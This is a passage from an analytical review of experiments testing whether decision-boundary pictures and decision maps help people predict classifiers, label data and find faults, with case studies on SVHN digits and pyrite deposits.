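The clinic's classifier has the decision boundary glucose = 200 − 2.5 × BMI for 50-year-olds. Suppose that in a new group of patients the true line between high and low risk is glucose = 190 − 2.5 × BMI. The classifier then misclassifies every patient in the strip between the two lines, which is 10 milligrams high. A drawing of the decision boundary shows only the upper edge of that strip.

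Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary from experience. Participants played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Participants could instead press a button to compute the right answer, which earned and cost nothing. Accepting a recommendation therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind. The researchers made the rule for defects random, so participants could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

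With practice, people's decisions came closer to the best possible ones. In one game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She then learned to distrust the blue ones too, but made another mistake on a red one before she settled on the general rule. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

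People did better when Marvin's errors could be described by one combination of features, such as "red and square", than by two. They also did better when the errors followed the rule without exceptions, and generally when the objects had fewer visible features. Each condition had 25 participants, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones, which may have made learning look easier than it is.

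Participants learned from immediate feedback on every decision, but a doctor may wait years to discover that a "low risk" patient has developed diabetes, and by then has probably forgotten what the boundary looked like in that area. A picture could help by putting similar errors close together, as Rodrigues and colleagues do with white dots for misclassified test images. However, if the errors depend on features the picture leaves out, they will look random, and people learn such errors less well.

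### Predicting a classifier from similar images

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to decision maps because it uses the kind of layout on which many such maps are built. Its classifier labelled photographs as related to baseball or not, based on 4,096 features from a neural network. t-SNE reduced these features to two coordinates, placing each image on a plane. Some participants saw the four images closest to the one they were judging, but none saw the plane itself.

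The 149 participants each judged three blocks of 20 images. For each image, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, and then learned what it was. Only one of the two groups saw neighbouring images, and only in the second and third blocks. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

| Block | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
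| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference in the third block was far too large to be chance. But the classifier labelled 14 of the 20 images in each block correctly, so someone who ignored the classifier and always predicted the true label would have scored 14. The group with neighbours barely beat that score, and the other group fell below it.

Participants may still have learned something. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, which made the task harder. People predicted better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's label, so they were evidently using the neighbours. Some of the more successful participants also changed their minds about what the classifier relied on. One had expected bats and gloves to matter but decided that the field and the players' uniforms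 mattered more.

Seeing the neighbours also made participants' own labels less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. In a block of 20 images, this is an increase from about 0.2 mistakes to about 1.4. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that seeing images grouped the way the classifier groups them changed how people perceived them.

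If decision maps have the same effect, they could weaken the judgement supervisors need to catch errors. A photograph of a cricket match that lands in the middle of the "baseball" zone might start to look like baseball to them. As with the apartments, supervisors could guard against this by labelling the input before they see where it falls on the map.

### A direct test of boundary pictures

Bowman and Church (2019), in *Challenging users' perceptions of decision boundaries in machine learning systems (WIP)*, designed an experiment to measure what a boundary picture adds to forward prediction. The task is to sort colours into "blue", "green" and "neither". The features are hue, saturation and lightness. The user labels some colours, and an SVM learns from these labels. The software next asks about the colour for which the SVM's two most likely labels are closest in probability.

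The software also asks the user to predict how the SVM would label a new colour, and compares the answer with the SVM's label. One version of the system shows only the colour, while the other also shows the decision boundaries. If the picture helps, users of the second version should make fewer wrong predictions. Bowman and Church planned to ask for predictions before the user had labelled any colours, after a few labels and after many, to see whether the picture is more useful early or late. They also wanted to know whether the order of the colours affects how people label them, and whether seeing the boundaries reduces this effect.

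The paper describes a working prototype and plans for pilot studies, but reports no results.

One weakness of the design is that the SVM learns from the user's own labels, so it will increasingly agree with the user. If it agrees on 90% of colours, a user who ignores the picture and just names the colour will predict the SVM correctly 90% of the time. Of 50 test colours, only the five on which they disagree would show whether the user knew anything about the SVM in particular. Testing equal numbers of colours on which the SVM and the user agree and disagree would solve this, just as *Evaluating Explainable AI* balances cases that a model gets right and wrong.

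Colours also make the task unusually easy to picture. A user can see all three features of a colour at once and imagine a slightly greener or darker version. A doctor cannot do this with seven test results, so even a clear benefit for colours would not show that a slice or a decision map helps with the clinic's patients.

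## Whether boundary pictures help people find and correct faults

Another way to judge boundary pictures is to see whether people can use them to improve a classifier. A person looks at a map, guesses what is wrong with the classifier, changes the training data to fix it and measures the accuracy again. If accuracy rises, the picture may have helped, even though nobody tested what the person understood. This evidence is weaker if something else could also have raised the accuracy.

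### Labelling new examples with a map

Unlabelled data are often plentiful, but labelling them is expensive because it takes an expert. In *Visual Analytics for Machine Learning*, Rodrigues (2020) tested whether a decision map helps a person label extra training examples. The tool draws the data on the map and outlines misclassified points in white. It then adds unlabelled points in grey, 20 at a time, and draws lines from a selected point to its five nearest neighbours in the full data. The user labels the points that seem clear and skips the rest. After each batch, the tool retrains the classifier and redraws the map, and the user can undo labels that lowered the accuracy.

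In the first experiment, for example, the user noticed a small cluster of errors at the bottom left of the map and labelled a few points there. After retraining, that area had fewer errors and the rest of the map had changed little.

Three of the five experiments used artificial data with ten features. The other two used Fashion-MNIST, one with four types of clothing and the other with all ten. The table gives accuracy on validation data. The last column shows the accuracy when the classifier received correct labels for the same number of randomly chosen points.

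| Classifier and data | Labels added by user | Before | User's labels | Automatic labels for all points | Correct labels, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two artificial classes | 25 | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| Small neural network, two artificial classes | 58 | 58.9% | 75.1% | 60.7% | 72.5% |
| Small neural network, three artificial classes | 79 | 68.8% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 76.6% |
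| Convolutional network, four types of clothing | 77 | 85.3% | 86.6% | 25.2% | 86.2% |
| Convolutional network, ten types of clothing | 53 | 73.0% | 73.2% | 10.6% | 72.9% |

Accuracy rose in all five experiments. The user was not allowed to look at the images or feature values, yet 85% of the labels for the ten types of clothing were correct, so the display contained information about the classes.

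Something seems to have gone wrong with automatic labelling on the clothing data, which makes the comparison there less impressive than it looks. The automatic method reduced both networks to about the accuracy of random guessing. Even 77 automatic labels, about 55 of them wrong, lowered the four-class network's accuracy from 85.3% to 60.1%, averaged over ten runs. That few wrong labels among 2,000 correct ones should do little harm, so the network may have failed to train at all in some of the runs.

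The last column is a fairer test, and for clothing the user's advantage shrinks to 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points. With all ten types, adding correct labels at random lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, so differences of a few tenths probably mean little. In the first experiment, the user's lead of 3.5 points is seven of the 200 validation examples.

The gains were much larger for the small neural networks, but the first of these started with an accuracy of only 64% on its own training data, while a logistic regression reached 87.5% on very similar data. Rodrigues suspects overfitting, but an overfitted network usually does well on its training data, so poor training is the more likely cause. In that case, almost any extra examples might have helped, and 58 random ones provided most of the gain. With three classes, the user did far better than random labelling, but the automatic method came within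 half a point of the user's result without any human effort.

Benato, Grosu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-in-the-loop* that only one user did these experiments, with a single split of each dataset. The comparison with random labels also favored the user, because the tool reported accuracy on the validation data. The user could therefore discard batches that did badly on the same data used for the final score.

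The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the map. Rodrigues describes the lines to each point's true neighbours as very important for choosing labels, but an ordinary scatter plot could also show these lines. Benato, Telea and Falcão beat automatic labelling in 2018 with a coloured scatter plot and no map, although their users could look at the images. To measure what the map adds, someone would have to repeat the task with everything on the screen except the coloured background.

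According to the thesis's abstract, maps can also guide data augmentation, the creation of new training examples, but the five experiments involve only labeling existing ones. Rodrigues acknowledges that the overall gains over the original training data were limited.

### Correcting automatic labels

Benato and colleagues ask the user only to correct labels that software has already assigned. They start with true labels for 1% of the images. An algorithm spreads these labels from image to image across a two-dimensional projection, and each unlabelled image takes the label it can reach by the path whose longest step is shortest. If an image can reach a labelled cat by steps of at most 2 units, but can reach a labelled dog only with a step of 3, it is labelled a cat. One badly placed image can therefore link two clusters and pass the wrong label to a whole group.

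A network learns from these automatic labels, called pseudo-labels, and its new features produce a new projection. After a few rounds, the user sees a decision map of a classifier trained on the result. Other displays show where the projection and its inverse have large errors, since a patch of mixed colours there may come from those errors rather than from the classifier. The user relabels suspicious points, and the classifier trains again.

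Benato and colleagues report that this significantly improved classifiers with little effort, on a simple dataset and a difficult biological one in which some classes were much rarer than others. In *Decision Boundary Maps for Supporting User-Driven Pseudo-labeling*, Grosu (2024) reports that both experts and non-experts consistently corrected wrong labels and improved several classifiers in a limited time. Results from multiple users are better evidence than one person's, but these users had several aids besides the map, as in Rodrigues's experiments.

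The method also measures the classifier's performance against the pseudo-labels, so the user doesn't have to label a separate validation set. But a classifier then scores higher if it repeats the pseudo-labels' mistakes. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90% and one that copies every mistake scores 100%. The user would need at least a small set of true labels to tell the two apart.

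In their LCIP paper, Wang and colleagues cite pseudo-labelling as a use of decision maps, but also ask how anyone can be sure that a map shows the classifier's behaviour when it covers so little of the input space. This may not matter much for correcting labels, because the user needs the map only to pick out suspicious points and can then look at the images.

### Filtering the 3s and 7s

Watkin and colleagues used a Shapley map of the SVHN street numbers to decide how to change the training images. The map had separate zones for light and dark 3s, and photographs from the zones for "7" showed the same division. They concluded that brightness was splitting each class.

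To remove the split, Watkin and colleagues applied a Sobel filter to the 3s and 7s. The filter measures how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel, so it keeps a digit's edges and discards its overall brightness. A network trained on the altered dataset was 1.3% more accurate. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues had filtered all ten digits in 2016 and gained 0.65% with the same kind of network. Watkin and colleagues attribute their larger gain to having used the map to choose which digits to filter.

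The result depends heavily on whether the test images were filtered. The paper's supplement describes filtering samples of the digits 3 and 7 to create a variant of the dataset, but does not specify whether this included the test set. If it did, only a 3 or a 7 could appear as a drawing of edges, so the network could rule out the other eight digits from the image style alone.

Eliminating all confusion between a 3 or a 7 and the other eight digits would raise accuracy by roughly 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the reported gain. This estimate assumes that all ten digits are equally common and that errors are spread evenly over the 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, 32 of which are of this kind. The original network mislabelled 4.7% of the photographs, and 4.7 × 32/90 is about 1.7.

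The rise in accuracy suggests that the researchers filtered the test images by class, as well as the training images. Training on filtered 3s and 7s would have taught the network that an unfiltered photograph never shows either digit, so it would probably have mislabelled most unfiltered test photographs of them. Unfiltered copies of the two digits in the training set could also explain the gain, but the supplement does not mention any. In real use, nobody could filter photographs by class, because that requires already knowing which digits they show.

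The paper also gives a single figure for the gain, with no repeated runs. Watkin and colleagues fixed the random seed, which helps others reproduce the result but does not show how much the gain would vary with another seed. A more convincing test would add edge-filtered copies of the 3s and 7s to the training data, leave the test photographs unchanged and repeat the training with several seeds.

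Their observation about brightness may still be correct, since they checked it by looking at photographs. But separate zones for light and dark digits are not necessarily a fault, because a network can recognise both well. To find out whether brightness causes errors, one would have to compare the error rates for light and dark 3s.

### A classifier of mineral deposits

In the pyrite case study, Wang trained classifiers on 3,571 samples to assign each sample to one of six kinds of origin based on 11 trace elements. Geologists usually do this with a scatter plot of two elements, which they choose by experience. A decision map uses all 11 elements and is still a picture that geologists can inspect.

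Wanting a good map affected Wang's choice of classifier. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, a random forest was right 98.4% of the time and an SVM 94.2%. Map accuracy, measured here against the true classes, was 88.6% for the forest and 92.6% for the SVM. Wang took the forest's lower map accuracy as a sign of poor generalisation and chose the SVM. But the inverse projection may just have reproduced the samples too roughly for the forest to classify them correctly. A supervisor who chose classifiers this way might pick a less accurate one because its map looked better.

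Wang then applied the SVM and its map to 110 samples from Zaozigou, a gold deposit in China whose data had not been used to build either. Geologists disagree about whether the deposit is magmatic or orogenic (formed from hot fluids during mountain building). The SVM labelled 74 samples orogenic, and 72 fell in the orogenic zone of the map. This supports the orogenic view, which rests on independent dating of another mineral, but counting the SVM's labels would have given the same support without the map.

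The map added information about the 41 samples from sedimentary rock. The table shows how the SVM labelled them and which zones of the map they fell in.

| Origin | SVM's label | Zone on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Orogenic | 18 | 16 |
| Carlin-type (gold in sedimentary rock) | 23 | 6 |
| Sedimentary, without ore | 0 | 19 |

On the map, these samples formed two clusters, one inside the orogenic zone and one where the orogenic, Carlin-type and sedimentary zones meet. Wang suggests that the first cluster may have been in contact with ore-forming fluids. Geologists can test this hypothesis, which a list of labels might not have prompted.

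However, the map misrepresented the SVM's output for at least 19 of the 41 samples, since the SVM labelled none of them sedimentary. Judging by the counts, the map and the SVM disagreed on at least 26 of all 110 samples (24%), compared with 10% of the original test set. A geologist would most need a reliable map for a deposit unlike those in the training data, but Wang had judged the map's errors to be minimal from the test set. The map's sedimentary zone may be more accurate geologically than the SVM's labels, because the samples do come from sedimentary rock. A supervisor who relied on the map would then have a reasonable belief about the pyrite but would be wrong about how the SVM classified it.

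On maps coloured by single elements, lead between 10 and 100 parts per million matched the orogenic zone, and copper below 10 parts per million matched the zone for porphyry deposits, which form around bodies of magma. Wang proposes lead and copper as possible new indicators but says they have yet to be proven effective in practice.

Wang also notes that seeing how the elements vary requires a separate map for each one, that a single view cannot show everything of interest about a model, and that the maps need an expert to interpret them. Wang tested only one method of making maps, SDBM.

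### What a success proves

A map can help people find real faults even if most of what it shows is wrong. Suppose a map of a hospital's classifier has 20 islands, and a supervisor checks each one against labelled cases. Three are real faults, and the projection created the other 17. Retraining fixes the three, and accuracy rises. The map was worth making, but a supervisor who believed it without checking would have been wrong about 17 islands. The improvement also doesn't show whether the classifier has faults in parts of the input space that the map leaves out.

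Published successes are also selected, because researchers choose which datasets to show and may try several changes before one works. If retraining alone shifts accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of ten useless changes will appear to gain about 0.5 points on average. Rodrigues deserves credit for publishing the gain of 0.2 points alongside the larger ones.

Even a real and repeatable gain does not show that a map was the best way to achieve it. In the clinic, a table of error rates by age and sex takes seconds to compute, covers every patient with a known diagnosis and needs no projection. If the classifier misses 4% of the high-risk patients under 40 and 15% of those over 60, the table shows the difference, whereas a map might scatter the older patients over several zones. The same doubt applies to EasySVM's gain on the robot data.

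Another quick check is to sort inputs by the classifier's confidence. On maps of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Rodrigues found most errors close to boundaries or on small islands, and recommends looking there for inputs to label. But a list of the least confident predictions would probably contain many of the same errors. Active learning automates the search by having software choose which examples a person should label. Rodrigues left it out to test the map on its own, and remarks that one may wonder what the map adds when active learning is used. According to Benato and colleagues, Bernard and colleagues found that people who choose examples from a projection can do better than active learning when the projection separates the classes well. That result concerns scatter plots, so it does not settle whether colouring the background helps.

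An error table covers only the groups someone has thought to compare, and maps may help by suggesting others. The SVHN labels record which digit a photograph shows but not whether the digit is light or dark, so an ordinary table would not have revealed a problem with brightness. A map can bring such a group to a person's attention, and the person can then use a table of error rates to test whether the group matters. Looking through 100 misclassified photographs might also reveal the group, in less time than the 21 hours it took to estimate the Shapley values.

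Researchers could compare these methods by planting faults in a classifier, for example by mislabeling most of the dark 7s in its training data. They would give one group of users a decision map and another group error tables and the misclassified photographs, with the same amount of time. They would then count the planted faults each group found and its false alarms to see whether the map helped more than the tables and photographs.
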